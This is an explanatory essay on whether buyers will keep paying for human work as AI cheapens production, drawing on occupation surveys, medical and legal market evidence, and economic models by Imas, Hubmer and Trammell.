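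Software also needs repairs and updates after its release. If a human team costs $200,000 a year more than an AI for this work, each of the app's 10,000 customers has to pay another $20 a year, and each of the game's players another 20 cents. Cheap AI development could also reduce the number of customers per product, because more companies can afford to compete. If ten similar apps split the 10,000 customers equally, the extra cost of writing one of them by hand rises from $60 to $600 per customer.

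The studio receives $14 from each $20 sale, so the $600,000 it would save by using AI would be canceled if only about 43,000 of its million buyers, or 4.3 percent, boycotted the game. But players can't boycott AI-written code that they don't know about, and Steam does not require the studio to tell them. To benefit from using human programmers, the studio would have to advertise them and hope that players cared. Even if that worked, a million players would be paying for only four extra programmers.

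The buyer of a custom system may meet the programmers, explain his business to them and call them when something fails, so he has more reasons to value them than a player does. But he would have to pay the whole extra $600,000 for a system written by people himself. He can also buy the human work he values most without paying for the rest. If an experienced engineer charges $100 an hour, 200 hours of checking the AI's code, explaining it and answering for it would cost him $20,000, a thirtieth of that extra cost. He would then have the accountable person whom Rahman and colleagues' reviewers looked for.

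## Knowledge work: which jobs buyers want kept human

A company that hires an engineer to check AI-written code can meet the engineer, but most knowledge work passes through several people before it reaches anyone spending their own money. Companies buy much of what lawyers, accountants and analysts produce and use it to make or sell something else, so the final customer rarely knows the work exists.

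### Derived demand

Economists call the demand for such work derived demand, a term Alfred Marshall introduced in 1890. A business hires workers only because its customers want something the workers help produce. People want bread, so a bakery needs a baker and a bookkeeper. If customers like bread that a person kneaded, and can watch the kneading through the shop window, the bakery has a reason to keep paying a baker. It has less reason to keep a human bookkeeper, because customers cannot see the bookkeeping and few would ask about it.

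A legal memo is even further from the final customer. Suppose a yogurt company asks a law firm whether it can legally print a health claim on its tubs. A junior lawyer researches and writes a memo, a partner corrects it, and the firm charges $10,000. The company's head lawyer reads the conclusion and tells the marketing team to go ahead. A supermarket buys the tubs and sells them to shoppers for $4 each. If an AI drafted the memo and the partner checked it, the firm could charge $2,000.

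If the company sells two million tubs, the human-written memo adds 0.4 cents to the cost of each. Many shoppers might agree to pay that to keep a young lawyer in work, but nobody asks them. For shoppers to choose the yogurt for this reason, they would have to know about the memo from the company's advertising and care who wrote it. The law firm would also have to keep its promise not to use AI, which the company could hardly check. Otherwise, the head lawyer's only reason to pay the extra $8,000 is the quality of the memo.

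Marshall and the later economist John Hicks worked out that businesses cut back less on a kind of labor when it makes up a small part of their costs, because the saving barely affects the product's price, and more when they can easily replace it. The memo is a tiny part of the cost of yogurt, but an AI draft is a close substitute for it, and the head lawyer has a budget to meet.

Corporate buyers seem to think mainly about cost. In a Deloitte survey of more than 100 heads of legal departments at global companies, 78 percent ranked lower costs as the most important benefit of their law firms' use of AI, according to Legal Futures' *General counsel see lower bills as main benefit of AI*. Better quality came second, at 57 percent. Some respondents had committed to cutting their departments' costs by 20 to 40 percent within two to three years.

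KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, that AI should make the audit cheaper, and threatened to hire another firm. The fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). AI may explain only part of the cut, because KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well. Average audit fees were still rising in almost every European country at the time. But KPMG, which sells audits and knows better than most buyers what a human auditor adds, treated AI as a reason to pay less.

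Some legal clients appear to want their law firms to use AI. At a conference in March 2026, an executive of the law firm DLA Piper said that some clients refuse to pay for certain services if AI performs them. Engelland (2026), in *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026*, interprets this as bargaining by clients who want their firms to use AI and then charge less. Refusing to pay a lawyer's hourly rate for a task that AI finished in a minute does not imply a willingness to pay extra for a person to do it.

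People who make a will, file a tax return or see a doctor buy the work themselves and often meet the professional, so their own preferences matter. But personal contact has not always kept such work human. Susskind's *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on work once AI can do everything better than people, gives the example of tax software replacing a conversation with an accountant. Susskind thinks professionals often mistake the way people used to solve a problem, by talking to someone, for the solution they wanted.

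### A survey of 940 occupations

The most detailed survey of which jobs Americans want people to do is *Performance or Principle* (2025), by Simon Friis and James W. Riley of Harvard Business School. They asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person read the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations and said, for each, whether AI should help workers with their core tasks and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They answered first for AI as it was at the time, then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people at a much lower cost.

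For 30 percent of occupations, a majority supported full automation with current AI. That share rose to 58 percent with a hypothetical, more capable AI. Much of the resistance seems to come from doubts about quality that better systems could remove.

Friis and Riley also measured moral objections. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as that machines should be kept out of the job however capable they became, and the average gave a score from one to seven. Friis and Riley classified automating an occupation as morally repugnant if its score exceeded the midpoint of four by more than the margin of error. About 12 percent of occupations met this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

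| Strong moral objection | Score | Little moral objection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

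The occupations on the left involve caring for people, judging them or performing for them, while the work on the right mostly happens out of public view. Biostatisticians usually have a graduate degree, yet participants were about as willing to replace them as they were to replace switchboard operators, so expertise alone does not make people want a human.

The list includes therapists but not doctors, teachers, lawyers, accountants or software developers. Similar occupations on the list give some idea of where these would fall. Teachers of young children probably have strong protection, since childcare workers do, but we can't infer much from this about someone who teaches bookkeeping to adults. For lawyers, protection probably varies by task, since arguing at a hearing resembles a judge's work and sorting documents before a trial resembles a file clerk's.

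Accountants may divide in a similar way. Fraud examiners, many of whom are accountants, fall in what Friis and Riley call a "moral friction zone," where AI is capable of the work but people object to its use. Fraud examiners may accuse people of crimes, which accountants who prepare a company's books usually don't do. Software developers seem closest to biostatisticians, because both do technical computer work that the public never sees. That would put them among the least protected professions.

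These guesses could be wrong for any single occupation, and so could the survey. Each occupation got about 25 ratings, so the margin of error for the share of people who support automating it is around 20 percentage points. The overall figures of 30 and 58 percent are much more reliable because they draw on all 23,570 ratings.

People also seem to make these judgments about individual tasks more than whole jobs. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) reports interviews with academics and communications professionals about their use of AI. One academic would ask it for the key points of a lecture but would not let it write the lecture, because the lecture would then not be her own contribution. A marketer used it for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, because customers have to trust those. If buyers make similar distinctions, AI could take over much of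 the work even in occupations that score high on moral objection.

### From survey answers to spending

Friis and Riley's participants answered as citizens, and their views may differ from what they would choose as customers. Someone can believe that therapists should be human and still use a free chatbot because a therapist costs $150 an hour. Friis and Riley also described the future AI as both better and cheaper, so their survey can't separate the effect of quality from that of price, and they didn't ask what anyone would pay to keep a person in the job.

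*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI about 45 tasks, from booking travel to emotional support. Participants were more willing to automate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or their professional work. They wanted more automation of a task when they expected AI to save them money or trusted it more, and less when they thought they would lose the satisfaction of doing the task themselves. That satisfaction is a reason to do a task oneself, but not to hire someone else.

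The product itself can also change people's minds. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, 275 people compared two summaries of the same medical consultation, one by a doctor and one by an AI. About 71 percent thought the AI's summary captured the key issues better, and 62 percent found it more empathetic. The AI's summary was also more popular among participants who guessed wrong about which one the AI had written. The survey used only one pair of summaries, so the result may reflect a weak effort by one doctor. Still, it resembles the result of Conlon and Schwardmann's market for computer games, where buyers kept paying more for AI designs after learning that no person had designed them.

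Most evidence that people pay more for human origin comes from outside knowledge work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), which favors certifying human work, describes its own claim that human-origin labels raise willingness to pay as supported "in bounded domains." It cites research on provenance, handmade goods and AI art, none of which is professional advice.

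Buyers' preference for human work is only one thing that could keep a professional in a job. Some buyers want a person to be responsible for the result, and the law requires a licensed person for some tasks. These protections often overlap. For example, a patient may like her doctor, want somebody to blame if the treatment fails, and be able to get a prescription only from a licensed professional. But better AI affects each protection differently, and each keeps a different amount of work for people.

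### Preferring a human adviser

A preference for humans is easiest to see when someone would accept worse service to get one. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 patients awaiting hip replacements at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Most preferred a doctor who gave less accurate information to a more accurate AI on its own. Their age, education and general attitude toward AI made no difference.

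The patients were making a hypothetical choice with no price attached, and the AI that some of them saw was not more accurate than a doctor. A physician typed their questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers. For 12 patients, the chatbot had no access to the hospital's own information, and 15 of its 39 answers contained errors, which the doctors then corrected. For another 12, it drew on the hospital's documents, and 5 of 52 answers contained errors. This second group asked more questions than the patients who spoke only to a doctor. The averages were 52 and 20 according to the published summary, although the same figures also appear as each group's total number of answers. Either way, these patients used the chatbot heavily, though they would not have wanted to rely on it alone.

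Susskind suggests that some of this preference might last because AI understands people's emotions well but, he thinks, cannot feel them unless it becomes conscious. A dying patient may want somebody to share her distress, which a machine that merely recognized it could not do. The same could apply to a therapist, a priest or a teacher helping a troubled child, but would rarely apply to an accountant.

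He also expects tastes to change if AI becomes good enough. Few people would choose a human no matter how much it harmed their health, so most patients would probably accept a machine's diagnosis once it was accurate enough. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the marketing researcher Stefano Puntoni, one of Granulo's co-authors, suggests that the preference for human work may even grow as machines do more, but he is talking about goods that people buy to express themselves rather than services like diagnosis.

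The preference for human doctors seems to be partly a belief that they give better advice. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reviews research in which people tended to prefer medical advice from a human and were more likely to follow it. One explanation is that people think an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about their case. An AI that asked detailed questions and adjusted its advice could weaken that belief.

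### Wanting someone to answer for the work

Many people will accept AI's work as long as a person checks it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about using AI for eight health care tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 78 percent were open to AI translating for patients, but two-thirds of that group wanted a human to do the final review. Only 5 percent would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46 percent wanted it to have no part in those decisions. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI helping with their own diagnosis or treatment.

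Patients with prostate cancer gave similar answers in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*. None of the roughly 110 respondents would fully accept an AI's recommendation to start treatment, but only about 5 percent would reject it outright. Most would consider it, often then asking a doctor or doing their own research.

These surveys do not show why people want a human check. They may want someone to catch the AI's mistakes, a preference for quality that should fade as mistakes become rarer. Or they may want someone they can question, complain about or sue, and a more accurate AI would not meet that demand. Code reviewers gave both reasons for distrusting AI-written changes. A company could meet part of the second demand without employing a professional by accepting legal liability for its AI's advice and buying insurance.

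Reviewing finished work supports fewer jobs than doing it. If a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan and two minutes to check an AI's reading, a hospital that insists on human review needs a fifth as many radiologists for the same number of scans. These figures are invented, but fewer people are needed whenever checking is faster than doing the work. Review also protects people only if the reviewer actually checks the work, and a tired reviewer may approve everything.

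Professionals who use AI may appeal less to clients. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose described use of AI varied. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration and 3.15 when the doctor used it to plan treatment. Participants also rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. A doctor might therefore attract patients by avoiding AI or by not mentioning it.

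The people who can best afford a doctor who doesn't use AI are the least worried about AI in medicine. Pew found that 55 percent of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25 percent of lower-income adults. Upper-income adults were also more open to AI in all eight tasks. They may expect AI to assist a good doctor they still see, while poorer patients may fear getting AI instead of a doctor. But these results don't support the idea that wealthy people will pay extra to keep AI out of their treatment.

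### Licenses and legal duties

A legal rule can keep a person in a job even if no customer cares whether a human does it. Large companies in the UK can change auditors, as KPMG threatened to do, but they cannot go without an audit. US courts generally allow only a licensed lawyer to represent somebody else. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. Like the Indian law that reserves 11 kinds of textile for handlooms, these rules preserve jobs without any price premium.

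Moral objections may protect jobs mainly through such laws. A voter who would feel betrayed by an AI judge cannot pay extra for a human one, but she can support a law that requires human judges. Susskind argues that these objections will last only if people care about the process regardless of the outcome. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions better may change her mind if an AI gives clearer explanations.

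Rules that require a licensed person usually protect the person who signs the work, not everyone who prepared it. A partner can sign an audit that software mostly carried out, and KPMG's bargaining suggests that clients will then ask for a lower fee. Deloitte expects demand and pay to fall for paralegals, trainees and junior lawyers, while lawyers with technical skills earn more. Most programmers lack even this protection because writing ordinary software requires no license.

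In *Performance or Principle*, the occupations where the public resisted AI tended to pay better and to employ disproportionately White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that protecting these occupations could widen economic and racial inequality. File clerks, who have the least moral protection on the published list, would be among those who lose out.

### Employment in exposed jobs

The clearest signs of falling employment are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. By July 2025, the number of software developers of that age was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older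 workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

A taste for human work cannot easily explain that difference, since a customer who wanted human-written software would have no reason to want it only from people over 25. A more likely explanation is that AI did the simpler tasks that companies used to give beginners, while employers still needed experienced people to direct and check the work. Software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so AI may not be the only cause.

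Later evidence is mostly about expectations. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a four-country survey, 40 percent of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace their jobs, against 29 percent of manual and service workers. In Deloitte's survey, 58 percent of legal department heads expected their teams to stay about the same size, and 20 percent expected them to shrink, twice the share in 2024. Artificial Lawyer's *Some Clients See Law Firm Spend Drop, Just As AI Embeds* (2025) reports that some in-house legal teams were using AI and still hiring, partly because they were doing work they used to send to law firms. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) examines how exposed occupations fared, but its data end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks on their own.

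Even complete employment figures could not measure a human-made premium. Suppose two towns each had 100 accountants and now have 90. In the first, AI does half the work on every account, and businesses buy 80 percent more accounting because it is cheaper. Clients there don't care whether a person or AI does the work. In the second, AI could do all the work, but clients still buy 90 percent of the accounts from people because they prefer them. Both towns have the same number of accountants, but only the second has a premium. If AI became able to do all the work in the first town too, the accountants there would lose their jobs, while those in the second would keep theirs.

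Law firms' revenue and hiring alone can't show whether clients increasingly prefer human lawyers. Demand for legal work grew strongly in 2025, but Thomson Reuters' *5 Critical Insights from the 2026 State of the US Legal Market* attributes the increase to regulatory upheaval, trade wars and geopolitical instability. Corporate clients were also moving work from the most expensive firms to cheaper ones. Firms' rates rose by more than 7 percent that year, according to Engelland.

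Prices for the same service with different amounts of human work would be more informative. A source in Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* expects law firms to let clients choose how closely a person reviews the AI's work. If a firm charged $500 for an AI-drafted contract, $900 for one that a lawyer had checked and $3,000 for one that a lawyer had written, the number of clients who chose each would be good evidence of demand. Clients who paid $900 would mostly be buying assurance. Clients would be paying for human authorship only if they chose the $3,000 contract knowing that the checked version was just as good.

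## Economic models: would spending shift toward human work as incomes rise?

The buyers in the experiments and markets described so far had today's incomes and prices. If AI makes most goods much cheaper, people who still have an income will have money left over, and someone who now refuses to pay $15 extra for a handmade mug may no longer mind. Economists have built models of where the extra money would go. Alex Imas, who ran the experiments on exclusivity, expects a large part of it to reach human workers, while Philip Trammell, who doubts that status-seeking will keep people employed, expects human workers' share to shrink.

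### Labor share and income elasticity

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, land, buildings and companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Imas and Trammell together in 2026, puts the labor share at about 60 percent over a very long period.

Pay can rise even if labor's share of income falls. If national income rose from $100 to $1,000 while the labor share fell from 60 to 20 percent, workers' pay would rise from $60 to $200, and owners' income from $40 to $800. Trammell's essay for Forethought is about the share rather than the level of pay. He thinks pay could rise even after machines can do everything, but that it could also fall to zero. He cares about the share because it affects inequality, how much inheritance matters and who has influence over the future.

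Income elasticity measures how strongly spending on a good rises as income rises. If a family's income rises 10 percent and it spends 15 percent more on restaurants, its income elasticity for restaurants is 1.5. When the elasticity is above one, economists call the good a luxury, and its share of the budget grows as income rises. When it is below one, the good is a necessity and its share shrinks. Spending would shift toward human work as incomes rise if the things that only people can provide are luxuries in this sense.

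### From farms to services

About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and less than 2 percent are now, according to Imas. Machines made farms far more productive, and food became cheap. People ate more, but there is a limit to how much anyone can eat, so they spent a smaller share of their income on food. Workers moved to factories and later to services such as schools, hospitals and restaurants. Economists call this movement of spending and workers between sectors structural change.

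People at the time found the later steps hard to foresee. Imas told Patel that the economist David Ricardo first welcomed the machines of the Industrial Revolution, then decided they would put everyone out of work. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo was thinking of, but people spent the money they saved on other things, and others found work supplying those things.

Services grew partly because of Baumol's cost disease, a mechanism the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. If a factory worker makes one shirt an hour and a barber gives one haircut an hour, a haircut costs about as much as a shirt. New machines then let the factory worker make ten shirts an hour. Factories can pay more, and barbershops have to match them or lose their barbers. A haircut now costs as much as ten shirts, although the barber works as before. If people keep getting their hair cut about as often,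 haircuts take up a larger share of their spending.

Baumol's mechanism applies to haircuts only while they need a barber. If a robot could cut hair as well and as cheaply as machines make shirts, the price of a haircut would fall too, except for customers who insisted on a person.

A second reason for structural change is that richer people want different things, even when prices stay the same. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) tried to measure how much each reason contributed, using spending records of US and Indian households and employment data for 39 countries since the Second World War.

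Comin and colleagues estimated that the average US household had an elasticity of 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. It spent 12, 27 and 61 percent of its budget on these categories. If the household had 10 percent more to spend, its spending on services would rise 12 percent, and services would go from 61 to about 62 percent of its budget.

Their model combines both reasons in one equation. With the estimates for US households, it is approximately

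log(services spending ÷ manufactures spending) = 0.74 × log(services price ÷ manufactures price) + 0.48 × log(real consumption) + a constant

If services became 10 percent more expensive relative to manufactured goods, the household's spending on services would rise about 7 percent relative to its spending on manufactured goods, which is Baumol's effect. If prices stayed the same and real consumption (what the household can buy after allowing for prices) rose 10 percent, relative spending on services would rise about 5 percent.

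In this equation, unlike in many earlier models, the effect of income on what people buy does not fade as they get richer. Comin and colleagues estimated similar effects for households above and below the median income, and for India and the United States. This supports the idea that further growth would keep changing what people buy.

Incomes also mattered more than prices in the 39 countries. Income effects accounted for 98 percent of the predicted shift between farming and manufacturing within countries. For the shift between manufacturing and services, prices alone accounted for 27 percent and income alone for 84 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the two effects are not independent. Comin and colleagues credited prices with the full 27 percent, which left 73 percent for income. Imas's figure of over 75 percent comes from their 2019 draft. In the abstract of the published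 article, they say only that income effects account for the bulk of the change.

These percentages describe the shifts the model predicts, and the model accounts for only 57 percent of the variation in service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs. The economist Timo Boppart found that incomes and prices mattered about equally, using a different equation and US data.

Spending on services can also rise without much more spending on human work, because the services in the US household data include rent, electricity and television subscriptions as well as doctors and restaurants. For example, a family that moves to a bigger apartment as its income rises is buying more services, but not much more of anyone's time.

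### Richer households and the falling labor share

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured the human work in each purchase more directly. He used government tables that trace what each industry buys from others, so the labor in a restaurant meal includes the pay of farmworkers and truck drivers as well as the cook's. He matched these figures to household spending and found that richer households spent a larger share on labor-intensive goods and services.

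On its own, this pattern would raise the labor share as a country grows richer, but the US labor share has fallen. In a 2018 draft, Hubmer put the fall at 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. He attributes it to cheaper equipment and software. Their quality-adjusted prices fell 6.3 percent a year over that period, or about 80 percent in total. The labor share fell most for goods produced with the most equipment.

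Cheaper machines can raise or lower the share of income that goes to their owners, depending on how readily companies use them to replace workers. In his draft, Hubmer estimated that when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, companies use about 1.35 percent more machines per worker. Because the extra use outweighs the lower price, companies spend more on machines relative to labor. He calculated that the growing taste for labor-intensive goods offset this shift until the early 1980s. Equipment prices then began to fall faster, and the replacement of workers with machines outweighed the change in taste.

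Some economists doubt that the labor share has fallen. Imas told Patel about a paper that applied the same accounting rules to every year and found no fall. If that is right, Hubmer's two forces may have roughly balanced each other.

Hubmer's measure counts all labor equally, whether or not buyers know about it. For a hotel room, it counts the receptionist's pay and the pay of the programmer who wrote the booking system. His results therefore show that rich people buy things that currently take a lot of work to supply, but not that they want the work itself.

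### Imas's relational sector

Imas builds his forecast on these findings. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where the human provider is part of what the buyer values. It includes performers and craftspeople, but also teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, personal trainers and many restaurant and hotel staff.

1. AI makes ordinary goods and services, which he calls commodities, much cheaper.
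2. Cheaper goods leave people richer in real terms.
3. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward things with a high income elasticity.
4. Relational goods have an especially high elasticity, partly because people want what others cannot have, a desire that is hard to satisfy.
5. Relational work resists automation because replacing the person would remove part of what the customer is buying. Its price therefore rises relative to commodities, as haircuts did in Baumol's account.
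6. Spending and jobs move into the relational sector.

Imas also wrote a technical note that models the argument mathematically. In the model, automated sectors shrink as a share of national income and the relational sector grows. The fifth step strengthens this result but is not essential, because he argues that the relational sector would grow in importance even if AI spread through every sector at the same speed, as long as richer people wanted more of it.

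He supports the fourth step with a US government survey from 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. This fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because parents who pay for a university may mainly want their child to get the degree, and diners may just not want to cook. Such people would spend the same money even if they had no interest in the professor or the waiter.

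Imas expects that the labor share may shrink as automation advances, while relational work remains a substantial part of the economy. As evidence of relational work's potential size, he notes that education, care, hospitality, therapy and other local services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly three in ten workers.

The 50 million includes everyone who works in these sectors, many of whom never meet a customer, such as hospital billing clerks, laboratory technicians and restaurant dishwashers. Customers may value the presence of some of these workers, but nobody has counted how many.

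Even jobs with a strong personal element include other tasks. In the interview with Patel, Imas gives the example of a doctor who fills out insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. AI could take over everything except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. If patients would pay more for a person to do that part, he would count the job as relational.

The number of such jobs would still depend on how much more care people wanted. If a doctor now spends a quarter of her time with patients and AI takes over the rest of her work, she can see four times as many patients. The country would then need only a quarter as many doctors, unless patients came more often or stayed longer. Richer patients might well want longer visits, but someone would have to pay for the extra time.

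Imas acknowledges that his framework works best in rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift. Countries that rely on selling commodities to rich ones could lose their export markets. His forecast also requires people outside the relational sector to have money to spend. If the gains from AI went to a few owners, workers would depend on how much personal service those owners wanted.

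Past growth has also moved demand toward some kinds of workers more than others. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* (2026) reports that the sectors where spending rises fastest with income employ many high-skill and low-skill workers. In its model, rising and more unequal incomes explain 42 percent of the increase in high-skill workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016. For low-skill workers, the figure is 210 percent, which means that other forces cancelled about half of the gain. A shift toward personal services could therefore help lower-paid workers such as care workers and waiters.

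### Trammell's two-good economy

In many economic models of automation, labor's share of income ends up near zero because machines can do everything people do and eventually outnumber them, so the machines generate more total income than people do. In a model by the economists Ray and Mookherjee, one condition for a long-run decline in labor's share is that automation is technically possible in every sector.

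Trammell's essay for Forethought starts with a reason that condition might fail. Some goods, which he calls human-intrinsic, require a person by definition. Even if a robot could play the same notes, for example, it could not supply a concert by human performers.

Trammell shows with a small example that a mild taste for such goods could keep the labor share high. People can buy only two things: K, which machines make, and L, which is human work. Their satisfaction, or utility, is

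u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Both parts rise quickly at first and then level off, never exceeding 10 units of utility for machine goods and one unit for human work. The first small amount of machine goods is worth ten times as much as the first small amount of human work, so nobody in this economy has a strong preference for human work.

On average, each person has 5 units of machine goods and 1 unit of human work available, and a budget of 1. The prices can be worked out in three steps.

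1. A little more of a good adds utility at a rate that falls as people have more of it. For machine goods the rate is 10e^−K, which is 0.067 when K is 5. For human work it is e^−L, which is 0.368 when L is 1.
2. Prices must be in the same proportion as these rates. Otherwise, everyone would buy more of whichever good was the better value and its price would rise. Human work therefore costs 0.368 ÷ 0.067, or about 5.5 times as much as machine goods.
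3. The average budget must pay for all 5 units of machine goods and the 1 unit of human work. If p is the price of machine goods, then 5p + 5.46p = 1, so p is about 0.096. Human work costs about 0.52. Trammell rounds these prices to 0.1 and 0.5.

The average person spends 52 percent of her budget on human work, so the labor share is 52 percent. If machines became more productive and the supply of human work stayed the same, the labor share would eventually approach 100 percent.

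| Machine goods per person | Price of human work relative to machine goods | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that an extra unit is worth almost nothing. Once people have enough of them, doubling the quantity cuts their price by more than half, so total spending on them falls.

Human work is also a luxury in this economy. One person's budget can differ from everyone else's without affecting prices. Such a person spends first on machine goods, because human work adds at most 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, units of utility per unit of money. Machine goods add more than that until she has 4 units of them, which cost 4 × 0.096, or 0.38. If her budget is below 0.38, she buys no human work.

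Once her budget exceeds 0.38, she gets the best value by adding equal amounts of both goods. One more unit of each costs about 0.62 in total, of which 0.52 goes to workers, so the labor share of her spending rises with her budget toward about 85 percent, or five-sixths with Trammell's rounded prices.

| Her budget (average = 1) | Share she spends on human work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
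| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 81% |

Imas and Hubmer describe this pattern, in which rich people spend a larger share of their money on labor. Trammell argues that standard models overlook it because they treat everything the economy produces as a single good. In those models, labor keeps a high share of income only while companies need workers to make machines as well as consumer goods. In his example, concerts would still be scarce even if machines could build all the other machines.

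The result depends on the assumption that people eventually get tired of machine goods. If doubling the quantity of machine goods cut their price in half, total spending on them would stay the same, and so would the labor share. If the price fell by less than half, the labor share would fall. Most of Trammell's essay explains why he expects the price to fall by less than half.

### Other goods that stay valuable

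Trammell notes that other things besides human work would be scarce, including natural resources and newly invented products that factories cannot yet make in large numbers. Neither these nor human-intrinsic goods now dominate the economy. Mining makes up about 1.2 percent of US national income. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent, and workers' pay in those industries makes up less than 0.6 percent. If one of these shares grows until it dominates, the current figures give no reason to expect it to be the performers' share.

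Other goods stay valuable because people or governments need more of them than their rivals have. Trammell calls these contest goods and mentions weapons, cybersecurity, legal services and marketing. If two countries both double their armies, neither gains an advantage, but a country that stopped while the other continued would fall behind. He does not think this applies equally to all contest goods. In a lawsuit, extra spending may stop mattering once both sides have argued the evidence thoroughly.

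Some people may also never have enough of what machines provide. They might always want to live longer, fund more research, or give more to charity. One of Trammell's examples is a person who believes that every additional happy mind makes the world better and spends her fortune creating happy artificial minds. Because she would save more than other people, she would eventually own most of the wealth, and almost none of her spending would go to human workers.

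### The time that human services take

Trammell argues that once machines provide much better entertainment, the time a human service takes will deter customers more than its price. A play, for example, takes up an evening. Most people already pay to avoid some experiences, and Trammell says he would pay not to watch most movies. By the same reasoning, a rich passenger who prefers a driverless Waymo would not take an Uber even if it were free.

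He illustrates this with a second formula. Let M be the utility of spending all your time on machine-made experiences, and let L be the fraction of your time you spend with human performers or helpers:

u = (1 − L) × M + L

Spending all your time with people gives a utility of 1. If M is 0.8, each hour you move from machines to people makes you better off. If M rises to 1.2, each hour you move makes you worse off, and you would not pay anything for human services. Better machine goods make human work worthless in this example, whereas more machine goods made it relatively more valuable in the first.

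People want variety, so they are unlikely to switch entirely from one to the other, as the formula implies they would. Someone who spends most evenings in a spectacular virtual world may still want to see a friend's band on Friday. The objection also applies less to human work that takes none of the buyer's time, such as a handwoven blanket. Trammell answers that a human-made blanket takes up space at home that a more comfortable one could fill, and that a meal cooked by a person uses up appetite.

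In a footnote, Trammell considers whether people could add a small human touch to mostly automated goods, such as a single stitch in a machine-made sweater. This would take no extra time and hardly affect the quality. He doubts that anyone would value such a trivial contribution for its human origin. Adding the stitch would also employ very few people.

### New products

His third objection is that people keep inventing new things to buy. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that Mongolians would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers compared with everything else. They buy cars and smartphones instead, which no number of horses could replace.

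In his formula, this means that the limit on what machine goods can provide is not fixed at 10. If N is the limit and it rises with each invention, then

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose each person has 10 units of machine goods and 1 unit of human work. If there are only 2 kinds of machine goods (N = 2), people have little desire for more of them, and the labor share is 85 percent. If new inventions raise N to 10, people want more machine goods again and the labor share falls to 9 percent, even though the amounts of machine goods and human work are unchanged.

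Trammell uses Coca-Cola as an example of a single product with a fixed identity. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and now has less than 20 percent. If the only other soda had been 7Up, people would have tired of 7Up as companies made more of it, and Coke would have kept a large share. Instead, rivals developed many new drinks. Some Coke drinkers may have valued the original for its history, but not enough to stop most sales from going elsewhere. Trammell thinks human identity is a similar and probably weak advantage.

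Trammell argues that machines could eventually produce a far larger range of things than people can, because human work is limited to what a human body and mind can do. People can still invent new kinds of performance, such as a dance with new equipment, but only within those limits.

Spending on computing depends heavily on whether people find new uses for it. Patel notes that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet computing's share of the economy has fallen because the price of a transistor fell even faster. AI may have reversed this. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs more now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are better, because people have found more valuable uses for it. If inventors keep finding uses for machines this quickly, people will not tire of what machines provide.

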